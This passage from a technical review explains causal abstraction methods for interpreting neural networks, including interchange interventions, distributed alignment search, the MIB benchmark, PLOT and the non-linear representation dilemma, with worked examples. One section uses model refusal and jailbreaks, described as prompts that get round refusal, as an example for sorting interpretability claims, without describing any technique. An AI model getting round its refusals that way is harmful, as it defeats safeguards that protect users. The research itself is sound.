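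Researchers also tend to try many locations in a network and report the best, which favours locations that scored well by chance. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error δ by the number of locations. With 1,000 tests at each of 150 locations, this increases the margin of error from 4.3 to 6.6 points. This analysis concerns how precisely a score has been estimated. As Asiaee says, it doesn't settle whether the algorithm being scored captures the network's causal structure.

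### The language-inference experiments of 2021

The first large test of the whole procedure, by Geiger and colleagues, predates IIA. It used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences came from a template with quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs. For example, "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" contradict each other. The high-level model was the program that had produced the correct labels. It works up a tree, first finding the relation between matching words, then between the phrases that contain them, and finally between the sentences.

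Two networks were trained on 500,000 examples and tested on combinations chosen to be hard. BERT, a transformer already trained on English text, got 88.5% right. An older type of network that reads the sentence in both directions got 46.3%, although it had learned the training examples almost perfectly. BERT may have done better because it had learned something like the tree.

The tree has 14 variables between the words and the answer. Geiger and colleagues tested each on its own, using a version of the program that computes only that variable and then the answer. They looked for each variable in 11 of BERT's layers, at the tokens where it seemed most likely to be. This made 154 sets of experiments, each taking a little over an hour. They used 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and ran all one million ordered pairs of those examples.

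Geiger and colleagues didn't expect a perfect match, so they looked for the largest set of examples in which swaps between any two succeed in both directions. Within such a set, the program, reduced to the one variable being tested, is an exact abstraction of the network. For almost every variable, BERT had a set that they considered significant, while the other network's sets were much smaller. The relation between the two sentences' object phrases (say, "stale bread" and "bread") fitted best in BERT's fourth layer, at the adjective in the first sentence.

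Probes trained on 12,800 examples could decode the relation between the object phrases from nearly all the locations tested, but interchange interventions showed that only a few of these locations affected the answer in the right way.

This was good evidence that BERT uses some of the tree's intermediate results, but weaker evidence that it follows the tree. Each variable was tested separately, so the tests don't show that BERT passes results from one variable to the next as the program does. The most favourable sets of examples available were chosen after the swaps, and a set needed only one pair for which the swap should change the answer. The other pairs might have passed even if the swap had no effect. BERT also had help finding the structure, because its training data included the correct relation for every pair of matching phrases. Without those extra labels, its accuracy fell to 54.5%.

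### Building the structure in

A researcher who can measure how often swaps go wrong can also train the network to get them right. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call this interchange intervention training. The researcher starts with an algorithm and chooses which neurons should represent each variable. For every pair of base and source inputs, the algorithm's output after the swap is the label for the network's output after the same swap, and gradient descent reduces the difference. Gradients flow back through both the base run and the source run, since both contributed to the network's output. If the error reaches zero on all pairs, the algorithm, reduced to the variable being swapped, is an abstraction of the network.

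The AND network shows the effect on a small scale. It has two inputs, a and b. One hidden unit, which should stand for a, computes 0.45a + 0.05b. The other, which should stand for b, computes 0.05a + 0.5b. The network outputs "true" if the two units add up to more than 1. Their sum is 1.05 on (1, 1) and at most 0.55 on the other inputs. When a swap takes the first unit's value from the source (1, 0) and the second's from the base (0, 1), both units should stand for "true", but their sum is 0.95 and the network outputs "false". After one training step on a swap, the first unit's main weight had risen from 0.45 to about 0.50 and the second's from 0.50 to about 0.55, with small changes to the output weights and the threshold. The network's outputs on the four inputs stayed the same, while its IIA rose from 81.25% to 100%.

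In a larger experiment, a network received a grid of four handwritten digits. The top left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The training examples left out certain digits in certain positions, and the test examples contained those combinations. The percentages below are from Geiger and colleagues.

| Training method | Accuracy, training | Accuracy, test | IIA, training | IIA, test |
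|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.1 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 20.6 |
| Extra examples made by exchanging digits between images | 99.4 | 90.9 | 98.9 | 92.0 |
| Interchange intervention training | 99.6 | 93.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| Interchange intervention training, same position only | 99.4 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 16.9 |

With standard training, the network had an IIA of 88.8% on the training examples but failed every test example. Some of that score is easy to get, since exchanging a digit that isn't selected should not change the answer. The successful version of the method moved activations between positions, for instance from the bottom left to the top right, so the network had to process digits in places where no training image had them. Without these moves (last row), the advantage vanished, even though the IIA on training examples was the highest of all. Premise four therefore matters in practice, because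 a near-perfect score on one set of inputs gave almost no information about a set that differed from it systematically.

On the sentence pairs from 2021, training BERT with swaps from its middle layers onwards brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%. Training it instead with added examples, made by exchanging phrases between sentences, also gave excellent accuracy but very low IIA. So two versions of BERT that answer equally well can differ in whether a particular set of neurons holds an intermediate result. The second version may still hold that result elsewhere, because its training didn't require it to be in the neurons the researchers tested.

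Interchange intervention training can make a network fit an algorithm, but researchers have to test each ordinarily trained network to see whether it also fits the algorithm.

### Patching, mediation and scrubbing

Several other methods overwrite activations, and their names overlap. Geiger and colleagues suggest using "activation patching" for any intervention on a network's hidden vectors, and "interchange intervention" only when the new value comes from another input.

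A typical patching experiment uses two prompts, one that produces the behaviour of interest and one altered so that it doesn't. The researcher copies activations from the first run into the second and measures how much of the behaviour returns. The researcher doesn't use a hypothesised algorithm to predict the output, so if the behaviour returns, it means that the patched location carries whatever distinguishes the two prompts. If the prompts differ in several respects, the researcher can't tell from this experiment which difference matters.

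Causal mediation analysis, which originated outside AI, divides the effect of a change in the input into indirect and direct effects. The indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays the same but the mediator (some chosen neurons) takes the value it would have after the input change. The direct effect is the change in output when the input changes but the mediator doesn't. Changing the hand-built network's input from (0, 0, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 1, 1) raises y from 0 to 0.01. With h1 and h2 as the mediator, the indirect effect is the full 0.01 and the direct effect is 0. With k3 in the second hidden layer as the mediator, the indirect effect is 0 and the direct effect is 1, a hundred times the total effect. The two effects needn't sum to the total when the neurons interact. Mediation analysis shows how much of an effect passes through the mediator, but it neither requires nor can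 confirm a hypothesis about what those neurons represent.

Path patching tests whether the effect travels along a particular connection. One run computes the value a receiving neuron would take if only the sending neurons had their source values, and a second run on the base input sets the receiver to that value. In the example just given, sending the change in h1 and h2 to k1 alone changes the answer from yes to no, while sending it to k3 alone leaves the answer at yes.

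Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, begins with a hypothesized algorithm. It replaces each activation with one from a random input on which the corresponding variable has the same value. If h1 and h2 stand for B1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) should be interchangeable, because both mean "different". Parts of the network that are irrelevant under the hypothesis receive activations from inputs chosen without this restriction. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should preserve the network's performance. Scrubbing is thus a strict test of a hypothesis's claims about what is unimportant, but it never gives a variable a new value and checks that the answer changes accordingly. Geiger and colleagues point out that the method uses the algorithm only to select replacements and never intervenes on it.

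The two halves of the earlier table show why this matters. Swapping h1 alone succeeded in 87.5% of the 128 cases where B1 has the same value in both inputs, and in 50% of the others. Scrubbing would allow only the first group of cases for B1, but it could still catch the mistake because it would also fill the neglected h2 with activations from random inputs.

### Which claims the evidence licenses

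*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearl's three levels to sort claims of this kind. Its running example is refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round refusal.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
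| Changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or it will hold for new jailbreaks |
| On one prompt that got past the model, a certain change would have led to refusal | The change would have worked in this run | It would work for other prompts |

Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda argue that patching shows that a set of components is sufficient to shift the output, but not that the set is necessary or the only one that is sufficient. For example, a network might have two neurons that carry the same signal, and an output that is on if either neuron is. Restoring one neuron in an altered run brings the behaviour back, but disabling it in a normal run changes nothing because the other neuron keeps the output on. Running the experiment in both directions, as they recommend,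 would show that the neuron is sufficient but not necessary.

Asiaee's results on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fit the argument. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Restoring three attention heads recovered 96.4% of the model's preference for "Mary", and restoring thirteen recovered 97.2%. Both sets are sufficient by most standards, so we can't identify either as *the* circuit from the score alone.

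Joshi and colleagues go further and hold that necessity is a counterfactual claim, which interventions averaged over many prompts can't establish, and that such claims are mostly unverifiable in practice. This seems too pessimistic for claims about the network's own activations, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the relevant neurons disabled. Their worry is stronger for claims about concepts, such as "Without its representation of harm, the model would have complied." To verify that, a researcher would have to know which activations represent harm and what values they would otherwise have had. Replacing activations with zeros or averages in the hand-built network showed how much can depend on the choice of those values.

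Their other main concern is identifiability, which means whether the evidence singles out one answer or only a class of indistinguishable answers. Their example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be distinguished only with a magnet. Similarly, the kinds of intervention available to researchers limit which algorithms they can distinguish. Swapping B1 alone couldn't distinguish the two-step algorithm from the one-step algorithm, but swapping B2 could.

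Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability should be judged by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would do well on that task but fail elsewhere. They cite probes that fail on new kinds of data, and edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question. The digit experiment, where IIA fell from 99.5% to 16.9%, is another example.

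To see how common overstatement is, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for each. About half could be read as claiming more than the method showed. That estimate depends heavily on how one reads ordinary verbs such as "encodes". They count it as a word that can carry a counterfactual claim, but many researchers who use it may mean only that a probe succeeded. They attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

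## Finding variables that are spread across many neurons

The interchange interventions described so far swap sets of whole neurons. This works in the hand-built network because h1 and h2 do nothing except compare the first pair, but little in gradient descent pushes a network towards such a neat arrangement. Suppose a layer passes its activations on through weighted sums. We could rotate its vector of activations, which mixes the neurons together, and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. The outputs would stay the same, and so would the error on the training examples, so training doesn't favour giving each variable its own neurons. This argument is weaker for a layer with ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. Paul Smolensky, David Rumelhart and James McClelland described such distributed representations in 1986, in which a concept is spread across many neurons and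 each neuron contributes to many concepts.

### A variable on a diagonal

Suppose the hand-built network passes its two comparisons through a layer of just two neurons, without ReLU:

m1 = p + q
m2 = p − q

As before, p is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, and q does the same for the second pair. The rest of the network computes y = ReLU(|m2| − 0.99m1), which is the old output formula rewritten in terms of m1 and m2, so the answers don't change. But each neuron now depends on both pairs. On a plot of m1 against m2, changing the first pair moves the point along one diagonal, and changing the second pair moves it along the other.

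The earlier example uses the base (1, 1, 1, 0) and the source (0, 1, 0, 0). When B1 comes from the source, the algorithm's answer is yes. The two neurons have activations (1, −1) on the base and (1, 1) on the source.

| Taken from the source | m1, m2 after the swap | Network's answer | IIA over all 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, −1 | No | 50% |
| m1 | 1, −1 | No | 50% |
| m2 | 1, 1 | No | 50% |
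| m1 and m2 | 1, 1 | No | 50% |
| Position along the first pair's diagonal | 2, 0 | Yes | 100% |

For the last row, turn the axes by 45 degrees so that they lie along the diagonals:

r1 = (m1 + m2)/√2 = √2 p
r2 = (m2 − m1)/√2 = −√2 q

In these coordinates, the base is (0, −1.41) and the source is (1.41, 0). Replacing the base's r1 with the source's gives (1.41, −1.41). Rotating back to the original axes gives m1 = 2 and m2 = 0, which are the activations for two differing pairs. Copying any set of whole neurons from the source works no better than leaving the base unchanged, even though the network follows the two-step algorithm perfectly.

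A smaller rotation is easier to miss. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* describes a network for AND whose weights rotate its two inputs by 20 degrees. Treating one neuron as one input and swapping its value gives the same output as the algorithm in 15 of 16 cases. In the exception, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). After the swap, the two activations add up to 1.54, which is below the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs "false" where the algorithm outputs "true". An IIA of 94% can therefore occur when the network implements the right algorithm but the test uses slightly wrong axes.

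The alignment map for such a layer consists of a rotation and a choice of which rotated coordinates stand for which variable. Causal abstraction allows maps of this kind.

### Distributed alignment search

In a small example one can work out the rotation by hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it by gradient descent:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activations of one layer, h_b and h_s.
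2. Multiply both vectors by a matrix R, which rotates them.
3. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run, and let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Make the matching swap in the algorithm and note its output.
6. Adjust R so that the network gives that output a higher probability, and repeat with new pairs.

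If m is a list with 1 for each swapped coordinate and 0 for the others, steps 2 to 4 give the layer the activations

h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ Rh_b + m ∘ Rh_s],

where ∘ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The loss is the cross-entropy

Loss(R) = −Σ log P(the algorithm's output after its swap),

where P is the probability that the network assigns to that output after its own swap, and the sum runs over the training pairs. Interchange intervention training uses the same kind of loss to change the network. In DAS the network's weights and the algorithm stay frozen, and only R changes. R must also be orthogonal, which means that it preserves lengths and angles and can't stretch some directions at the expense of others.

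The researcher still chooses the layer and k, the number of coordinates. If the algorithm has two intermediate variables, each gets its own block of coordinates. Some training examples swap one variable and others swap both, taking each from a separate source input. For the equality task, Geiger and colleagues trained R on 640,000 of these examples and kept 19,200 others for testing.

### The trained equality network

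Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples, and it reached perfect accuracy on random vectors that were not in its training data. The table gives the IIA in percent for the two-step algorithm and for two simpler alternatives. Before working out the answer, one alternative computes only whether the first pair matches, and the other only copies the first object.

| Search method | Neurons in the layer | Dimensions per variable | Two-step, layer 1 | Two-step, layer 2 | Two-step, layer 3 | First pair only, layer 1 | First object, layer 1 |
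|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 16 | 1 | 88 | 51 | 50 | 85 | 51 |
| DAS | 16 | 2 | 97 | 54 | 50 | 85 | 50 |
| DAS | 16 | 8 | 100 | 57 | 50 | 90 | 52 |
| DAS | 32 | 2 | 93 | 63 | 49 | 92 | 52 |
| DAS | 32 | 4 | 97 | 63 | 49 | 94 | 51 |
| DAS | 32 | 16 | 99 | 67 | 53 | 99 | 49 |
| Blocks of adjacent neurons | | | 60 | 56 | 52 | 64 | 50 |
| Neurons nearest to the learned rotation | | | 73 | 56 | 48 | 60 | 46 |

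In the first layer, DAS finds a nearly perfect match for the two-step algorithm but no match for the algorithm that copies the first object. By the third layer the match is gone, presumably because the network has already combined the two comparisons into an answer. These results are the best of three runs, scored on the same pairs used to train the rotation. Reusing the training pairs is less of a problem here because a rotation of 16 neurons has only 120 free parameters and could hardly memorise 640,000 cases.

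A DAS score is a lower limit on what the best rotation would achieve. With 16 neurons and eight dimensions per variable, the rotation for the two-step algorithm isolates both comparisons at 100%. The same rotation should isolate the first comparison on its own, but the separate search for that variable reached only 90%, so gradient descent seems to have stopped before finding the best rotation.

The comparison with whole neurons is weaker than it looks. The block search tried only sets of adjacent neurons, though there are about 601 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. This explains how the neurons nearest to the learned rotation could beat it. The row for adjacent blocks also appears, with the same nine figures, in the results for a quite different network, so at least one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

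That other network is BERT, trained to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The hypothesised algorithm has a variable for whether one word entails the other, and DAS found a subspace for it in the ninth layer with an IIA of 100%. A perfect IIA doesn't show whether the subspace holds the relation itself or only the two words. Geiger and colleagues then ran a second search inside the subspace and found that it split almost perfectly (97% to 98%) into parts that stand for the individual words. BERT had stored the two words there, and later layers could compute the relation from them. The same test on the equality network scored at chance, so its subspace for "the first pair matches" holds the comparison and not the objects.

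Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that answer equality questions at chance. DAS couldn't raise the IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because some of the many random directions happen to push the output the right way. DAS is flexible enough that it needs controls when the network is large.

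### A price comparison in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) later applied DAS to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Each token's vector in Alpaca has 4,096 numbers, so a rotation has 16.8 million entries, and repeating DAS for every possible k would be impractical. The paper's extension, Boundless DAS, also learns k. It orders the rotated coordinates and learns where one variable's block ends and the next begins. At first the boundary is soft, and coordinates near it take a mixture of base and source values. The boundary sharpens during training until each coordinate is either in the block or out of it.

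The prompt gave two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then a price. Alpaca had to answer yes if the price lay between the bounds and no if it didn't. It answered correctly 85% of the time when the bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart. Wu and colleagues wrote down four algorithms that solve the task.

| Algorithm | Variable swapped | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
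| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | About 50% |
| Left and right boundary | That, and whether it is below the upper bound | 86% | About 50% |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the bounds | 70% | About 60% |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds, as a single value | 72% | About 60% |

The algorithms with boundary checks fit much better. They are compatible, since the left-boundary algorithm only leaves one check for the final step. Where a score exceeds Alpaca's own accuracy, the swap has sometimes corrected a mistake. The checks appear around layer 10 of 32, a token or two after the price, and later at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. Each check takes up 5% to 10% of the dimensions.

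The low score for bracket identity is weaker evidence, because Wu and colleagues searched only from the first digit of the price onwards, and the bounds come earlier in the prompt. Alpaca could well represent the bracket at those earlier tokens and use it at later ones through attention.

The Alpaca experiments had more thorough controls than those on the equality network. A random rotation at the best early location cut the IIA for both boundary checks from 83% to 53%. An alignment trained on one bracket (5.49 to 8.49 dollars) scored 94% on that bracket and 95% on another (2.51 to 5.51). The IIA was 83% when irrelevant text preceded the instruction, and also when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. It was still 71% on inputs that Alpaca got wrong, which suggests that Alpaca performs the same checks on those inputs and makes its errors afterwards.

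The most informative control used a model of the same design with random weights. It couldn't do the task, yet Boundless DAS found alignments in its first layer with an IIA of up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. Wu and colleagues also found a subspace that made the model output "dog" and "give". The IIA of these alignments fell to 0% with new brackets, added text or different answer words, while Alpaca's alignments held. Transfer to new inputs is therefore better evidence than the IIA itself, though a subspace can transfer and still change the answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

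### Comparing ways of locating variables

DAS needs a hypothesis first. Other methods divide a layer's activations into pieces without one, and the researcher then looks for pieces that match a variable. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Many researchers had hoped that these directions would correspond to concepts.

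Until 2025, researchers tended to test their own methods on their own tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Half of it measures how well a method locates a given variable. For PCA, SAEs and plain neurons, gradient descent learns which components to swap, while a baseline swaps the whole vector. Each entry below gives the IIA for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, in percent, first averaged over layers and then in the best layer.

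| Method | Position of the answer | Letter of the answer | Carry in addition | Continent of a city | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77, 91 | 94, 100 | 54, 65 | 75, 83 | 58, 64 |
| Chosen neurons | 66, 73 | 86, 100 | 47, 58 | 68, 80 | 53, 59 |
| Chosen PCA directions | 53, 74 | 65, 99 | 37, 56 | 62, 74 | 48, 54 |
| Chosen SAE directions | 58, 65 | 80, 99 | 38, 55 | 64, 72 | 50, 57 |
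| Whole vector | 46, 68 | 77, 100 | 35, 45 | 53, 62 | 47, 53 |

The answer's position and letter are variables in an algorithm for multiple-choice questions that first finds the right choice's position in the list and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right choice is fourth in the base input, where the letters are A to D, and second in the source input, where its letter is K. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model answer B, and replacing the letter should make it answer K. A perfect score for the letter is easy to get, because copying a whole vector from the source late in the run carries over the source's answer. The position is a harder test, and DAS clearly outperforms the other methods on it.

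It came first on most variables, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that builds its directions to maximise the score. But on the smaller Gemma 2, for instance, its best layer for the carry reached 35%, against 44% for PCA and SAE directions. SAE directions were generally no better than single neurons, although both had the same help in choosing what to swap. Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions across neurons are better units than neurons, but that SAEs don't reliably find the right ones.

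No method clearly isolated the carry variable. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the carry is 1. Replacing it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues rate the results as chance for Gemma 2 and as faint signs of success for Llama 3.1. These models may add without carrying, or they may store the carry in a form that no rotation can isolate.

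The benchmark's organisers then invited others to beat these scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team entered this half, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the rotated coordinates through a function that squashes large values, and the other adds a small non-linear network during training. Both raised the best score for a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 64% to nearly 80%, and for its continent from 83% to 89%. The gains on multiple choice were small, and the squashing version did no better than DAS on the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that such an expressive method may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

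### Choosing the site before fitting

DAS is also slow when the layer that holds a variable is unknown, because each layer needs its own rotation. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, propose finding the layer first by comparing the effects of swaps. For every variable in the algorithm and every candidate site in the network, they record how swapping it changes the output on the same list of base and source pairs, and they call this record an effect signature.

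In the hand-built network, for example, suppose the base is (0, 0, 0, 0). The source (0, 1, 0, 0) changes the first pair, (0, 0, 0, 1) changes the second, and (0, 1, 0, 1) changes both. A 1 marks each case where the swap flips the answer.

| What is swapped | Effect signature |
|---|---|
| B1 in the algorithm | 1, 0, 1 |
| B2 in the algorithm | 0, 1, 1 |
| h1 and h2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| h3 and h4 | 0, 1, 1 |
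| h1 alone | 0, 0, 0 |

B1 clearly belongs with h1 and h2. In a real network no signature matches exactly, so Chang and colleagues match them all at once using optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Each variable has the same amount of mass to distribute among the sites, and sending mass to a site is penalized more as the squared distance between their signatures grows. The solution is a table of weights showing how strongly each variable goes with each site. When most sites are likely to be irrelevant, a variant of the method can send those sites almost no mass.

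The researcher can use the weights to choose a layer, then run a second round to match variables to smaller pieces within it. A separate set of pairs is used to choose how many pieces to swap and how strongly, and a third set is used to compute the final score. Instead of the second round, the researcher can run DAS in the chosen layer only. The results below are for Gemma 2 on the benchmark's multiple-choice task, averaged over both variables and five runs.

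| Method | IIA | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DAS in every layer | 89.6% | 510 minutes |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 87.5% | 25 minutes |
| PLOT alone, with PCA directions | 86.1% | 68 minutes |
| Chosen PCA directions, without PLOT | 85.7% | 15 minutes |

Choosing the layer first cuts the time by 95% and lowers the score by two points, about the spread between runs. However, the method in the last row, which comes from the original benchmark, scores within two points of PLOT with DAS and takes less time. In a small recurrent network that adds binary numbers and has only four candidate sites, PLOT followed by DAS matched full DAS at 99.1% and took 15 seconds instead of 55.

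On the hierarchical equality task, Chang and colleagues reached an average IIA of 99.3% without rotation, compared with 99.7% for DAS. They used individual neurons from all three layers, but each swap could move a neuron part of the way to its source value, or beyond it. So the 60% for blocks of adjacent neurons in 2023 reflects the limits of that search as much as the network. Still, shifting many neurons by different amounts is not the same as finding a group of neurons that represents the variable. Chang and colleagues say that a high IIA supports the match only on the pairs they tested, and doesn't establish an abstraction.

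### Are variables always linear?

DAS looks for variables in linear subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts). It can succeed only where the linear representation hypothesis holds, which says that networks encode concepts in such subspaces. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, describe a version of the hypothesis with two parts, that each feature is a direction and that it is one-dimensional. They note that Chris Olah later called the first part more significant. The strong form of the hypothesis adds that networks encode concepts only linearly.

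There is good reason to expect linear encoding, because each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and can therefore directly use a concept that lies along a direction. Early work on word vectors, which give similar words similar lists of numbers, already relied on this. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The DAS results add causal evidence, because swapping a linear subspace changed the answer as the algorithm predicted. They give less support to the idea that each variable occupies only one dimension. In the equality network, one dimension per variable gave 88%, and it took eight to reach 100%. In Alpaca, 5% to 10% of the vector means 200 to 400 dimensions for one yes-or-no variable. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs a plane rather than a single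 dimension. DAS could still find that plane.

Csordás and colleagues found an encoding that DAS can't find. They trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. These networks read one token at a time and carry a single vector forward. The smallest networks stored the tokens at different orders of magnitude along shared directions, an arrangement the researchers call an onion. Larger networks stored the tokens in linear subspaces.

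A one-dimensional example shows why rotation fails here. Suppose an activation stores two digits, the first as units and the second as tenths, so that 3.7 means "3, then 7". If the source activation is 5.2, replacing only the first digit should give 5.7. Swapping the whole activation gives 5.2 instead, and rotation can't help because there is only one dimension. Separating the digits requires rounding down, which is not a linear operation. A real onion representation has more dimensions, but every direction still mixes several of the onion's layers.

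The onion representation is a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis, though only in small networks of a type that most language models no longer use. It also makes a poor DAS score harder to interpret, because DAS searches only for linear encodings. Llama 3.1 might encode the missing carry variable as an onion, a possibility Mueller and colleagues mention, but a failed linear search can't show whether it does. A non-linear alignment map could settle the question only if the map couldn't do the addition itself.

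## How many algorithms one network can be said to implement

An alignment map that can itself do addition could make a network look as if it adds when it doesn't. But several algorithms can fit one network even when the map only groups whole neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to search almost exhaustively, then counted how many explanations fit.

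### Counting the explanations of a small network

The main example from Méloux and colleagues is a network with two inputs, A and B, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

Méloux and colleagues started their first search from the network, looking for circuits, which are sets of its neurons and connections that can do the task without the rest. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the activations. Each circuit allowed 536 labellings on average, for a total of 45,543 across all the circuits.

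One neuron can have several labels. Suppose a neuron computes s = A + B, so its activations on the four binary inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The neuron is an OR gate if the boundary between false and true lies between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if it lies between 1 and 2. The rest of the network can rule out a label. If the only other hidden neuron is t = ReLU(A + B − 1) and the output is s − 2t, then s can't be an AND gate, because (0, 0) and (0, 1) would have the same labels but need different outputs. In a network with more neurons, another neuron's label can often distinguish these two inputs.

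The second search started from the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of computing XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", and tried to match the gates in each to groups of neurons. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

At first it seems that one network can't follow both. A network of almost the same size shows how it can:

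s = A + B, t = ReLU(A + B − 1), r = A
d1 = ReLU(s − 2t + r − 1), d2 = ReLU(s − 2t − r)

The answer is 1 if d1 + d2 is above 0.

| A, B | s, t, r | d1, d2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In the first hidden layer, let s stand for "A or B" and t for "both". Whichever inputs the values of s, t and r come from, the answer is 1 exactly when s is at least 1 and t is 0, so "A or B, but not both" has an IIA of 100%. In the second hidden layer, let d1 stand for "A without B" and d2 for "B without A". The answer is 1 exactly when at least one of them is above 0, so the other algorithm also has an IIA of 100%. Both algorithms are constructive abstractions of this network. They don't contradict each other, because each describes one layer and leaves out the other, and either is wrong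 only if presented as the full account.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. By that standard, a gate produces two incompatible explanations if the next layer copies its value. Some of the 159 assignments may therefore be parts of one longer explanation. The 45,543 labellings are weaker evidence, since they didn't have to pass an interchange intervention. The counts probably exaggerate the number of explanations that really conflict, but they show that a perfect IIA doesn't single out one algorithm or one location.

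Larger networks had more explanations. Among networks where the searches found any, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, perhaps because fewer neurons went unused. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which are tiny, contained 3,209 valid circuits on their own.

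### Naming the wrong input as the cause

A restricted set of inputs can make even a very simple explanation wrong. Suppose a network copies each of its two inputs, x1 and x2, to a separate hidden neuron and outputs the copy of x1. Suppose also that it only receives (0, 0) or (1, 1). Someone proposes a causal model in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2, where Y1 stands for x2, Y2 for the hidden copy of x1, and Y3 for the output.

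This model passes. On (0, 0) all three variables are 0, as they should be. Setting the hidden copy of x1 to 1 changes the network's output to 1, just as setting Y2 to 1 changes Y3 to 1. The remaining cases also match. The model is still wrong, because it has x2 as the cause of the output, and x2 has no effect on the network's output. Testing the input (1, 0) would reveal the mistake, because the model predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

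Restricting the explanation to inputs where x1 equals x2 would make its predictions correct, but it would still name the wrong cause. Interchange interventions can't reveal this, because they take their values from those same inputs. A sentence template can tie two features together in the same way, for example by always making the first person mentioned the subject of the next sentence. The remedy is to test inputs that separate the two features, even if the network would rarely receive them.

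### A theorem about unrestricted maps

In these examples, each variable stands for whole neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the alignment map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions. The proof concerns the kind of abstraction researchers test in practice, where the swapped values come from runs on real inputs.

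| Assumption | Plausibility |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. | True of texts and digital images, but not of vectors of arbitrary real numbers. |
| In every layer, different inputs give different activations. | True with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, as the paper proves. ReLU can make it false in other networks. |
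| From every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer, without a tie. | Can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice. |
| The network has a separate neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and a spare neuron in each layer. | Likely when the network is large and the algorithm small. |
| The network gives the right answer to every input. | Reasonable for a network worth explaining, though few networks are perfect. |

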